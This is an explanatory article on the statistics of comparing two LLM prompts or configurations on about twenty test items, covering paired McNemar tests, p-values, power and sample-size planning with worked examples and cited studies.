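# Testing prompt and configuration changes on about twenty benchmark items: significance, power and false conclusions

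## What does a twenty-item comparison of two prompts measure?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People who build products on one steer it mainly through its *prompt*, the standing instructions it receives with each user's message. The prompt is part of the *configuration*, which is everything a team can change around the model, including the model version, the tools it may call, the documents it retrieves and its temperature (a setting for how much chance affects its choice of words). Teams commonly check a change by running the old and new configurations on the same set of test questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and comparing the totals.

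Each scored question, task or conversation is an *item*, and one pass of a configuration over all the items is a *run*. A comparison often uses only about twenty items, so each counts for about five percentage points, and a new prompt that scores 20 points higher than the old one got about four more items right. Whether that difference is a real improvement or luck depends on how the results on individual items changed and on what the team wants to know.

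### Why the sets are so small

The best-known public benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which underlies the usual error bars), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that these questions are mostly easy for current models and look little like the work people give them. Questions that do resemble real work require experts, who are expensive. One of their examples is CUAD, a set of 510 contracts. Law students labelled the contracts and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, which cost around $2 million in total. That is roughly $3,900 a contract, so twenty contracts would cost almost $80,000 at the same rate.

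Some benchmark items are scarce even when there is money to produce them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems in theoretical physics. Every answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature, which ruled out anything the contributors meant to publish soon. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. Running the test is also slow. Most tasks had a limit of eight hours for each agent (a model that works on a task by itself, using tools), and the team ran the full set only once per agent to save time and money.

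Product teams use small test sets because they start with the failures they already know about from the bug tracker and the support queue. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on such failures. When people have to grade the answers, the time and expense also limit the number of items.

Small test sets are regularly used outside companies too. Each American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that researchers also use to test language models, has 15 problems. The tool-use test from LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, has 20 questions in which the model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Bowyer and colleagues use this test to show how the usual error bars become unreliable at that size. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 43 "Discover"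 problems, in which the model must work out what follows when the conditions of a physical theory change. The reported scores without tools range from 18.60% (8 problems) to 74.42% (32 problems), so the decimals overstate the precision.

Correcting one answer that was wrongly marked because of an error in the answer key moves a score by five percentage points on twenty items, compared with two on fifty. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and the model had been right.

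### One comparison, item by item

Suppose a team rewrites the prompt of its support chatbot, and the score rises from 12 out of 20 to 16 out of 20. Both prompts answered the same twenty items, which makes this a *paired comparison*, and the team can sort the items by what happened under each prompt:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 11 | 1 (broken) | 12 |
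| **Old prompt wrong** | 5 (fixed) | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Six items *flipped*: one prompt got them right and the other got them wrong. The new prompt fixed five and broke one. (Statisticians call flipped items discordant pairs.)

Only these six say which prompt is better. The new score is 11 + 5 and the old score is 11 + 1. Subtract, and the 11 drops out:

(11 + 5) − (11 + 1) = 5 − 1 = 4

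The three items that both prompts failed added nothing to either score. An item that both prompts pass or both fail adds the same amount to each total, so it cannot favour either prompt. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for such paired scores, is therefore based on the items where the prompts disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares two ways of scoring models on the same pairs, likewise notes that pairs on which both measurements agree "carry no information about a difference between them". That is true of the direction of the difference, but the agreed items still affect its size, because a net gain of four items is 20 percentage points on a set of twenty and one point on a set of four hundred.

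The two totals don't show how many items the new prompt fixed or broke. A rise from 12 to 16 could come from four items fixed and none broken, or from eight fixed and four broken. In the first case, the new prompt gets everything right that the old one did, plus four more items. In the second, the prompts disagree on more than half the set, and a customer whose question the old prompt answered correctly has a fair chance of getting a wrong answer from the new one. A team that saves only the scores cannot tell these cases apart, so it should save the result for every item.

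A change in the total score can understate how many individual results changed. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent with web search and again without it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 of 50 problems both times, but it solved two problems only with search and two others only without it. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with search and 26 without. Its results changed on 17 problems, with 11 solved only without search and 6 only with it.

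Flips also happen when nothing has changed. Most models give somewhat different answers from one run to the next, and Anthropic describes each task as having its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. An item with a 50% success rate under both prompts will flip in half of all comparisons. A set with twelve such items would produce six flips on average even if the new prompt had no effect. The number of flips is therefore weak evidence that the prompt did anything, but the five-to-one split in their direction might be better evidence.

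### The terms of a significance test

A significance test measures how surprising that five-to-one split would be if the new prompt made no difference, an assumption called the *null hypothesis*. Under this assumption, a flipped item is as likely to be a fixed one as a broken one, so the six flips behave like six tosses of a fair coin. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. For this split, it is about 0.22.

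Before looking at the data, the team picks a *significance level*, usually 0.05. Statisticians call a result significant if its p-value is at or below this threshold. The p-value and the threshold are easy to confuse, but they come from different traditions. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to weigh the evidence in the case at hand. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule, including a threshold fixed in advance, that would limit errors over many repetitions. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, blame the blending of the two traditions for the common mistake of reading a p-value as an error rate.

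A test like this can produce two kinds of error. A *false alarm* (a Type I error) is a significant result for a change that did nothing. The significance level limits how often this happens. At 0.05, at most one in twenty useless changes will produce a significant result in the long run, if the test's assumptions hold. A *missed effect* (a Type II error) is a real improvement that fails to reach significance.

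*Power* is the probability that the test comes out significant when there is a real effect of a stated size. The size has to be stated because any test set detects a large improvement more easily than a small one. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and the smallest true difference that a design detects that often is its *minimum detectable effect*. On a small test set this effect can be large, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* warns, and then only big improvements have a good chance of being detected.

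A *confidence interval* gives a range of values for the difference between two prompts, rather than a yes-or-no answer. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains it as many tests in one. Besides "no difference", the team could test "the new prompt adds 10 points" or "the new prompt adds 30 points", and the values with a p-value above 0.05 form the 95% interval. If many teams compute such intervals with a valid method, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. The 95% describes the method over many uses, not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value.

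### What the p-value does not say

The calculation that produces 0.22 assumes that chance was acting alone, so the result cannot be the probability of that assumption. For this reason, Greenland and colleagues call it backwards to read 0.22 as a 22% chance that the new prompt did nothing.

The probability that a change did nothing depends partly on how plausible the change was to begin with, and the table does not contain that information. If someone mistakenly runs the old prompt twice and labels the second run "new", chance can still produce five fixed items and one broken one. The p-value is still 0.22, although the probability that the change did nothing is 100%. The same counts also give a p-value of 0.22 when the old prompt lacked the company's refund policy, the new prompt contains it, and all five fixed items are about refunds. Hardly anyone who read those five answers would put the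 probability of "no effect" anywhere near 22%.

Training does little to prevent this mistake. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. In a 1986 survey, Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a result with p = 0.01 from two groups of 20 people, and six statements about what it meant. All six were false, but three of them were each accepted as true by between 60% and 86% of the psychologists. Later researchers gave the same six statements to people who teach research methods, and 80% endorsed at least one.

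A p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, not only the null hypothesis. The coin-toss model also assumes that the flips are independent. GLM's 11 gains without web search include four linked problems on electronic structure. With web search, the agent had made a sign error early in its analysis, and the error affected all four. Counting them as independent tosses treats one error as four pieces of evidence. Counting them as a single gain changes the tally from 11 against 6 to 8 against 6, which looks much more like chance.

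### Three questions for the same table

People use tables like the one above to try to answer at least three questions, and often do not notice when they switch from one to another.

**Did the new prompt do better on these twenty items?** It did on this run, by 16 to 12, and no statistics are needed to show that. One run of each prompt leaves some doubt about whether the new prompt *tends* to do better on these items, because a second run could give different answers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*.

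**Would it do better on new items of the same kind?** This is usually what a team cares about, because its customers will not ask the same twenty questions. Keller and colleagues call performance on the whole population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Estimates of it are more uncertain because chance also affects which questions were chosen. NIST's *New Report*, which announces their publication, charts results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The chart shows that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

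A claim about future items also requires test items that resemble them. A set built from a bug tracker may not, because it contains only the failures that users reported. Counting those original failures as the old prompt's score also biases the comparison, because the old prompt then starts at zero and any retry, even with the same prompt, can only match or beat it. A fair comparison therefore requires running both prompts on the items again.

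**Should the team adopt the new prompt?** The table is only part of the evidence. The new prompt may be slower or use more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), and Anthropic suggests tracking both on the same tasks. The kind of error matters too. If the five fixed items concern the tone of a greeting and the broken one sends a refund to the wrong customer, a net gain of four is a poor reason to switch. If the change costs nothing and the team can undo it in a minute, it may reasonably go ahead on much weaker evidence than a scientific claim would need. Greenland and colleagues insist that a statistical test should never be the only input to a decision. Statistical significance also doesn't make a difference important, though 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists believed that it did in one of the surveys that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed.

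## How large must a difference be to count as significant on twenty items?

On twenty items, the standard exact test can give a significant result only if one prompt gets at least six more items right than the other, a difference of 30 percentage points. Often the gap has to be larger. In the running example, the score rises from 12 to 16, a gap of four items, so the result is not significant.

### Working out the p-value by hand

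The exact McNemar test compares the flipped items with tosses of a fair coin. To see why the coin is fair, suppose each prompt answers an item correctly 90% of the time. The probability that the new prompt fixes this item, meaning the old prompt fails and the new one succeeds, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability that it breaks the item, meaning the old prompt succeeds and the new one fails, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two probabilities are equal whenever both prompts have the same success rate on the item, so the team does not need to know how hard its items are. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on testing clinical AI agents for bias, uses this symmetry to show that the test is valid even with a single run of each configuration.

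The running example has six flips, five fixed and one broken. Six coin tosses can come out in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. One of them has six fixed items, and six of them have five fixed items and one broken. That makes seven outcomes at least as good for the new prompt as the observed one. Another seven are just as lopsided in favour of the old prompt, and they count too:

p = (7 + 7) / 64 ≈ 0.22

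The rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% is therefore not significant. For any number of fixed and broken items, the formula is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of flipped items, m is the smaller of the fixed and broken counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

The test compares the number of flips in each direction, so it cannot detect effects that cancel out. If a new prompt fixes three questions about refunds and breaks three about deliveries, p is 1, even if both changes are real.

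### Why p-values come in steps

Six flips can split 6 to 0, 5 to 1, 4 to 2 or 3 to 3, so the only possible p-values are 0.031, 0.22, 0.69 and 1, respectively. When all the flips go the same way, the p-value is 1 for a single flip and halves with each further one, reaching 0.0625 for five flips and 0.031 for six. A comparison with fewer than six flipped items can therefore never be significant at the 0.05 level. If the new prompt in the running example had broken nothing, it would have scored 17 out of 20, and p would still have been 0.0625.

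Each broken item means that the new prompt has to fix more:

| Broken items | Fixed items needed | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 items (30 points) | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 items (35 points) | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 items (40 points) | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 items (45 points) | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 items (45 points) | 0.049 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 items (50 points) | 0.041 |

The table stops at five broken items because a change that breaks six of the twenty can fix at most fourteen, and a split of 14 to 6 gives p = 0.12.

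*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example that falls on one of these thresholds. On 20 problems, a repair method fixes eight answers and breaks one, which raises the score from 8 to 15 and gives p = 0.039. If it had fixed only seven, p would be 0.070.

A gain of 30 points is the smallest that can be significant, but it is not always enough. A new prompt that raises the score from 12 correct items to 18 may have fixed six items and broken none (p = 0.031), fixed seven and broken one (0.070), or fixed eight and broken two (0.11). To be significant, an improvement from 12 must therefore reach either 18 with no items broken or at least 19. These thresholds apply to the observed difference, which luck can make larger or smaller than the true one.

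Many real comparisons would produce fewer than six flips on twenty items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of choosing which frames of a video to show a model. In two of its comparisons, 35 and 41 of 200 questions flipped, or about four in twenty. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tried three prompts for sorting scanned documents into categories. Across four models and two test sets, switching prompts flipped between 4% and 16% of the documents, or about one to three in twenty.

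Some of those prompts made a real difference. When Larson and Leach added category definitions that matched how the collection's own annotators had used the labels, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose by 6.2 points. The new prompt fixed 3,654 of 38,377 documents and broke 1,285, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At the same rates, a set of twenty documents would contain about two fixed ones and, more often than not, no broken one, which is too small a difference to be significant under any version of the test.

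### When the old prompt already does well

A new prompt can only fix items that the old one got wrong. If the old prompt scores 15 out of 20, a new prompt that gets all twenty right fixes five items and breaks none, so p = 0.0625. Even this improvement from 75% to 100% accuracy is not significant. An improvement can reach significance only if the old prompt scores 14 or lower, and at 14 the new prompt must get all twenty items right.

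Adding items that the old prompt already passes does not help. A prompt that scores 95 out of 100 also leaves five items to fix, so a perfect score by the new prompt gives the same p-value of 0.0625. The old prompt must fail at least six items for an improvement to be significant.

If the old prompt passes 15 or more of the twenty items, the test can show that a new prompt is worse but not that it is better. For example, a drop from 15 to 9 is significant if the new prompt breaks six items and fixes none. That may be enough for a team that only wants to catch regressions before a release. If the old prompt passes five items or fewer, no decline can be significant.

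The same ceiling appears in larger studies. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) compares test suites by how many deliberately altered copies of a program they catch. For three of the four programs it could score, the suites caught roughly 98.6% to 100% of the copies, so two suites could differ on very few of them. The paper therefore reports one of its two main comparisons as "no effect detectable at this design's power" and never as "no effect".

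### Would another test give a different answer?

Several other tests are in common use, and some of them need fewer fixed items. The table gives their p-values for a few small splits, with significant results in bold:

| Fixed to broken | Exact | Mid-p | One-sided exact | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 | **0.046** |
| 5 to 0 | 0.063 | **0.031** | **0.031** | **0.025** |
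| 5 to 1 | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 6 to 0 | **0.031** | **0.016** | **0.016** | **0.014** |
| 7 to 1 | 0.070 | **0.039** | **0.035** | **0.034** |

The running example, 5 to 1, is not significant under any of them.

The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed split, whereas the exact p-value counts all of it. For a 5 to 1 split, the exact p-value is 14/64. The observed split and its mirror image account for 12 of those 14 outcomes, so counting half of the 12 gives a mid-p value of 8/64 = 0.125. When the new prompt is ahead, the mid-p value equals the exact p-value for a comparison with one more fixed item. Every threshold in the earlier table therefore drops by one, to 5, 7, 9, 11, 12 and 14 fixed items, and a perfect score after a baseline of 15 becomes significant.

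*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) shows how the exact and mid-p tests can differ, using a medical study of almost the same size. Doctors tested 21 children for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so the change is significant at the 0.05 level only under the mid-p test.

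A one-sided test counts only the outcomes that favour the new prompt, which halves the p-value. According to *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, researchers should use one only if they can explain why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction the same way as a difference too small to be significant.

A team can use a one-sided test if it will keep the old prompt unless the new one is significantly better, because "worse" and "no clear difference" then lead to the same action. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses a one-sided exact test to decide which changes a self-improving agent should keep, and proves that the limit on false alarms holds when a change makes the agent worse. A team that would investigate a sharp drop, or tell others that the new prompt does harm, needs a two-sided test because it is interested in both directions.

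The team also has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before it sees the data. *The Search for Significance*, which examines published p-values in experimental psychology, points out that readers cannot verify when this choice was made, so researchers may switch to a one-sided test when the two-sided one fails. Suppose a team sees five fixed items and none broken, then decides to test only for improvement and reports a p-value of 0.031. If all five had broken instead, it would have tested only for harm and reported the same p-value. Chance produces one of these two results in 6.25% of comparisons with five flips, so the team's actual p-value is the two-sided one, 0.0625.

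Fisher's exact test is for two separate groups, such as twenty patients who take a drug and twenty others who do not. It uses only the totals, so it gives p = 0.065 for scores of 12 and 18 out of 20, however the individual items changed. The paired test gives p = 0.031 if the new prompt fixed six items and broke none, and p = 0.11 if it fixed eight and broke two.

An unpaired test would be the right choice if each prompt had been tested on its own set of twenty questions. When both are tested on the same questions, as in Larson and Leach's comparison, an unpaired test is, in their words, "both invalid and less powerful". In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that across 40 comparisons of models from a public leaderboard, a standard unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

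Many software packages offer a large-sample McNemar test, which approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a chi-square curve. It squares the difference between the numbers of fixed and broken items, then divides by the number of items that changed. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With four fixed items and none broken, this gives 16/4 = 4, or p = 0.046. But a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row in 2 of 16 cases, so the exact p-value is 0.125. A team using the large-sample test could therefore report a rise from 12 to 16, with nothing broken, as a significant improvement when the exact test shows it is not.

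The curve is a good approximation only when there are many flips. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) applies a common rule of at least about 25 flips, which is more than twenty items can produce. A *continuity correction*, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring, mostly brings the result close to that of the exact test. For the 21 children it gives 0.077.

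The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It repeatedly draws twenty items at random from the original twenty, allowing repeats, and counts how often the improvement disappears. With four items fixed and none broken, it disappears only if a draw misses all four, which happens with probability 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.023, even further from the exact test's 0.125 than the chi-square result. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which measures how rewording a request affects email agents, uses the exact test for this reason. In 20 of its 114 comparisons on one set of email questions, fewer than ten items flipped.

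### How often chance alone gives a significant result

On twenty items, the exact test at the 0.05 level produces false alarms far less than 5% of the time. Suppose a new prompt has no effect and each item has a 20% chance of flipping, independently of the others. About 80% of comparisons will then have five flips or fewer, too few to be significant. Another 11% will have exactly six, and only one in 32 of those will be significant, because all six flips must go the same way. Adding up the chance of a significant result across all possible numbers of flips gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

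The false-alarm rate rises as more items flip, but it stays below 5%. It is about 0.03% when one in ten items flips, or one false alarm in roughly 3,000 useless changes, and about 2.3% when half of them flip.

With 20% of items flipping, mid-p has a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%, mainly because splits of 5 to 0 now count as significant. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the rates for thousands of combinations of sample size, success rate and correlation. For samples of 10 to 30 pairs, the highest rate was 2.8% for the exact test and 4.7% for mid-p. They recommend mid-p and advise against ever using the exact test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends mid-p for small AI evaluations with right-or-wrong scores.

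By the same measure, the chi-square test looks best of all. Its false-alarm rate in the 20% example is about 4.4%, close to the intended 5%. The rate never exceeded 5.4% in the calculations of Fagerland and colleagues, who consider the test acceptable for anyone who can tolerate slightly too many false alarms. But the false-alarm rate is an average over all comparisons, including the many with too few flips to be significant under any test. A team knows from its results how many items flipped. If exactly four did, a useless change has a 12.5% chance of a significant chi-square result. Splits of 4 to 0 (in either direction) account for about 60% of the test's false alarms in the 20% example.

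The exact test keeps the false-positive rate below 5% for every possible number of flips. With mid-p, the rate is 6.25% at five flips and 7.0% at eight. The excess is small, so mid-p is a reasonable default on twenty items if the team chooses it in advance. The exact test is better for a team that wants a guarantee and can accept missing more real improvements. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for evaluating the fairness of language models, avoids the choice by reporting an interval instead of a test for any subset with fewer than 25 pairs.

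A result that is significant under one test but not another is weak evidence either way. Kotawala found such a case even with 10,042 items: a gap of 0.46 points between two models had a p-value of 0.049 with the chi-square test and 0.054 with the exact test. On twenty items, a change that fixes five and breaks none has a p-value of 0.031 or 0.063, depending on the test.

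## How often would twenty items reveal a real improvement?

A comparison on twenty items usually misses a real improvement unless the improvement is very large. If a new prompt truly raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, the exact McNemar test gives a significant result in about one comparison in five. The true gain has to be about 46 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

### Working out the power

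A power calculation starts by assuming a real effect. Suppose a new prompt fixes 25% of all questions of a certain kind and breaks 5%, a true gain of 20 percentage points. These rates match the running example, in which the prompt fixed five of twenty items and broke one, but here they describe its effect on all such questions. The calculation finds how often a fresh set of twenty items would reveal the gain.

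Each item has a 30% chance of flipping, so a set has six flips on average. But 42% of sets have five or fewer, and then no split can be significant. If exactly six items flip, each of them is a fix with probability 25/30, or 5/6. All six have to be fixes, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33. Exactly six flips occur in 19.2% of sets, so this route to significance contributes 0.192 × 0.33, or 6.4%. The other rows of the table work in the same way:

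| Flipped items | Share of sets | Chance that the split is significant | Contribution to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 41.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 19.2% | 33% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 16.4% | 28% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 11.4% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 6.5% | 54% | 3.5% |
| 10 or more | 4.8% | 49% | 2.4% |

The contributions add up to 19.6%. A significant result is less likely with eight flips than with six, because with fewer than nine flips the result can be significant only if no item broke, and eight fixes in a row are less likely than six.

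The same calculation gives the power for other gains. In each row below, the new prompt breaks 5% of questions:

| True gain | Questions fixed | Power, exact test | Power, mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 3% | 8% |
| 20 points | 25% | 20% | 31% |
| 30 points | 35% | 45% | 58% |
| 40 points | 45% | 69% | 79% |
| 50 points | 55% | 85% | 91% |

The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 46 percentage points with the exact test and 41 with mid-p. Many teams can't improve by that much because their old prompt already answers too many questions correctly. For example, if the old prompt answers 60% of questions correctly, a new prompt that fixes every failure but breaks 5% of questions scores 95%. The exact test would miss this 35-point gain in about four out of ten comparisons.

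Power also falls as the new prompt breaks more items, even if the overall gain stays the same. The exact test detects a 40-point gain 87% of the time if the new prompt breaks nothing, 69% if it breaks 5% of items and 57% if it breaks 10%. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which follows individual items through successive revisions of a prompt, measures this *churn* separately from the change in the total score.

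Real prompt changes can produce much smaller gains than any in the table. For example, Larson and Leach reported a 6.2-point gain in sorting documents. At the rates behind that gain, a random set of twenty documents would give a significant result about 0.5% of the time.

### How many items would be enough?

A short formula gives the approximate number of items for 80% power at the 0.05 level:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share flipped − difference²) / difference²

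We can derive the standard error by scoring each item +1 if the new prompt fixes it, −1 if the prompt breaks it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, and their variance is the share of items that flipped minus the square of that difference. Dividing the variance by N and taking the square root gives the standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically is from the true one.

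A result is significant when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below the threshold half the time by chance, so power would be 50%. Raising power to 80% requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives the formula.

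For a 20-point gain with 30% of items flipped, it gives 7.84 × (0.30 − 0.04) / 0.04, or about 51 items. Smaller gains need many more:

| True gain | Share flipped | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% | 51 |
| 10 points | 20% | 149 |
| 5 points | 15% | 463 |

Larson and Leach's change, with a gain of 6.2 points and 13% of documents flipped, would need about 257.

Kotawala also turns the formula around to find the minimum detectable effect of a test set that already exists:

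minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(share flipped − difference²) / √N

The difference appears on both sides, but for small differences its square hardly matters and a team can leave it out.

Both formulas are too optimistic for small sets. For a 40-point gain with 50% of items flipped, the first gives a required sample of 17 items, yet the exact test has just 69% power with 20. If the new prompt breaks 5% of items, the second gives a minimum detectable effect of 36 points on twenty items, when the correct figure is 46. The formulas assume that the observed difference follows a smooth bell curve and that the test's threshold is exactly 5%, but neither is true when only a handful of items flip.

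The gap narrows as sets grow but does not vanish. Fagerland and colleagues averaged the number of pairs needed for 80% power over fifteen scenarios. For a 25-point difference, the exact test needed 49 pairs, the mid-p test 43 and the chi-square test 42. They caution against planning a study from these averages because the number needed varies so much with the success rates. The formula's answer is best treated as a minimum for the exact test.

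Simulation avoids the approximation. The procedure in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* is to assume the rates at which a change fixes and breaks items, generate thousands of artificial test sets, run the chosen significance test on each, and count how many give a significant result in the right direction. This takes minutes on a laptop. The assumed rates can come from an earlier comparison on similar items. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, accuracy differences and agreement rates between models on the development questions had correlations of 0.99 with those on the test questions.

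#### A shortcut that halves the answer

Some teams try to adapt a sample-size calculator designed for unpaired data. Kotawala gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60%, whose results on the same items have a correlation of 0.3. The paired formula gives a sample size of 1,028 items. A common formula for unpaired proportions gives 736, and a user who knows that pairing helps may multiply this by 1 − 0.3 and get 515, about half the correct number.

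The figure of 736 is too small because it accounts for the noise in only one set of scores, and a difference contains noise from both. A calculation for two separate groups gives 1,471 items per group, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. Kotawala traces the smaller figure to a standard textbook formula and two popular programs, G*Power and the pwr package for R. The output also depends on which test the user selects, so it is worth entering 65% and 60% to see which number the program returns.

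#### Which gain to plan for

The formula needs a target difference, and it is tempting to enter the gain the team hopes for. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the smallest gain that would change the decision. If a new prompt costs more to run and only a 10-point improvement would justify it, the team should plan for 10 points. If it cannot afford 149 items, Jarmak's advice is to narrow the claim or give no verdict, and to settle this before paying for the runs. (Sampling more answers per question can help too. In a worked example by Evan Miller, it lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.)

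The team also has to choose its target gain without using the results. Calculating power from the observed gain mostly restates the p-value, as Jarmak points out, because the calculated power is lower when the observed gain is smaller. A team that sees a split of 5 to 1 and then calculates a power of 20% learns nothing beyond p = 0.22. A power estimate of 20% would have been useful before the test, when the team could still have written more questions.

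### Counting flips and failures in advance

Since only flipped items affect the test, a team can also plan by asking how many flips it needs. *Qistas*, the fairness protocol, does this for pairs of requests that differ only in the social group they mention. A pair flips when the model answers one request and refuses the other. The table shows how lopsided the true split must be for the exact test to reach 80% power:

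| Flipped pairs | True split needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 96 to 4 |
| 9 | 91 to 9 |
| 12 | 87 to 13 |
| 15 | 84 to 16 |
| 20 | 80 to 20 |
| 25 | 77 to 23 |

For the prompt that fixes 25% of questions and breaks 5%, about 83% of flips are fixes, so detecting the improvement takes slightly more than 15 flips. With 30% of items flipping, that requires a little over 50 items, which agrees with the formula's 51. Twenty items produce about six flips, which is enough only if the prompt breaks almost nothing.

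This calculation changed the design of *Qistas*. The original plan had 30 pairs for measuring refusals. If 30% of them flipped, there would be nine flips, enough to detect only a model that nearly always refused the same group. The protocol now has 50 pairs, which is still enough to detect only strong asymmetries. Detecting a model that refused one group three times as often as the other among the flipped pairs would take about 30 flips, or 60% of the whole set. For subsets with fewer than 25 pairs, the analysis software reports an interval and no test. The software enforces this rule, so nobody can relax it after seeing the results, and the rule would apply to a twenty-item comparison.

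A team can also count how many items the old configuration fails. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) compared ways of having a model double-check its answers on 60 arithmetic word problems. The design had a calculated power of 8% for a 5-point gain, 56% for 10 points and 90% for 15. It would have needed 78 problems to detect a 10-point gain 80% of the time. These figures are based on the assumption that double-checking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which is why 78 is so much lower than the 149 in the table above.

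The model got only four of the 60 problems wrong. A method that corrected all four errors and introduced no new ones would have a p-value of 0.125, so the true power to detect an improvement was zero. Sethi acknowledges that counting the errors before the main experiment would have revealed this.

Three of the methods were also supposed to replace an answer when a check suggested it was unreliable, but they never replaced one on these problems, so the comparison could not show whether replacing answers helps. Similarly, if a team adds a paragraph about refunds to a support chatbot's prompt and only three of its twenty test questions concern refunds, the paragraph has only three real chances to help. The other seventeen questions mostly add random flips. The team needs more questions about refunds, since adding general ones will not help much.

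### Large benchmarks have the same problem

Complaints about low power are older than language models. The psychologist Jacob Cohen reviewed the power of published studies in his field in 1962. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* brought the argument to language technology in 2020, with an analysis of GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. On the three smallest test sets in the analysis, the typical claimed improvement was well below what the set could reliably detect:

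| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

The best models already scored above 90% on all three, so there was little left to gain. The paper estimated that only 46% of the published improvements it examined came from comparisons with adequate power.

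The same mismatch appears in recent papers on choosing which video frames to show a model, which often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* calculates that 200 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points. It also drew thousands of random 200-question subsets from its own 900-question results. In 35.8% of them, the configuration that was slightly ahead on the full set fell behind.

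Kotawala asked how many published rankings pass this kind of check. He took five open-weight models of similar size and compared every pair on four benchmarks, using their results on each question. This gave 40 comparisons. For each, he calculated how many questions a study would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, then compared that number with the benchmark's actual size. In eleven of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions for the gap it displayed:

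| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Too few questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

This analysis treats each observed gap as if it were the true one, which is risky when the gap is close to zero. Kotawala resampled the questions and found that four of the seven closest comparisons clearly had too few, while the other three may or may not have had enough. The formula worked well when he tested it on three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points. He drew 1,000 random sets of the recommended size for each pair, and between 80% and 83% of them gave a significant result.

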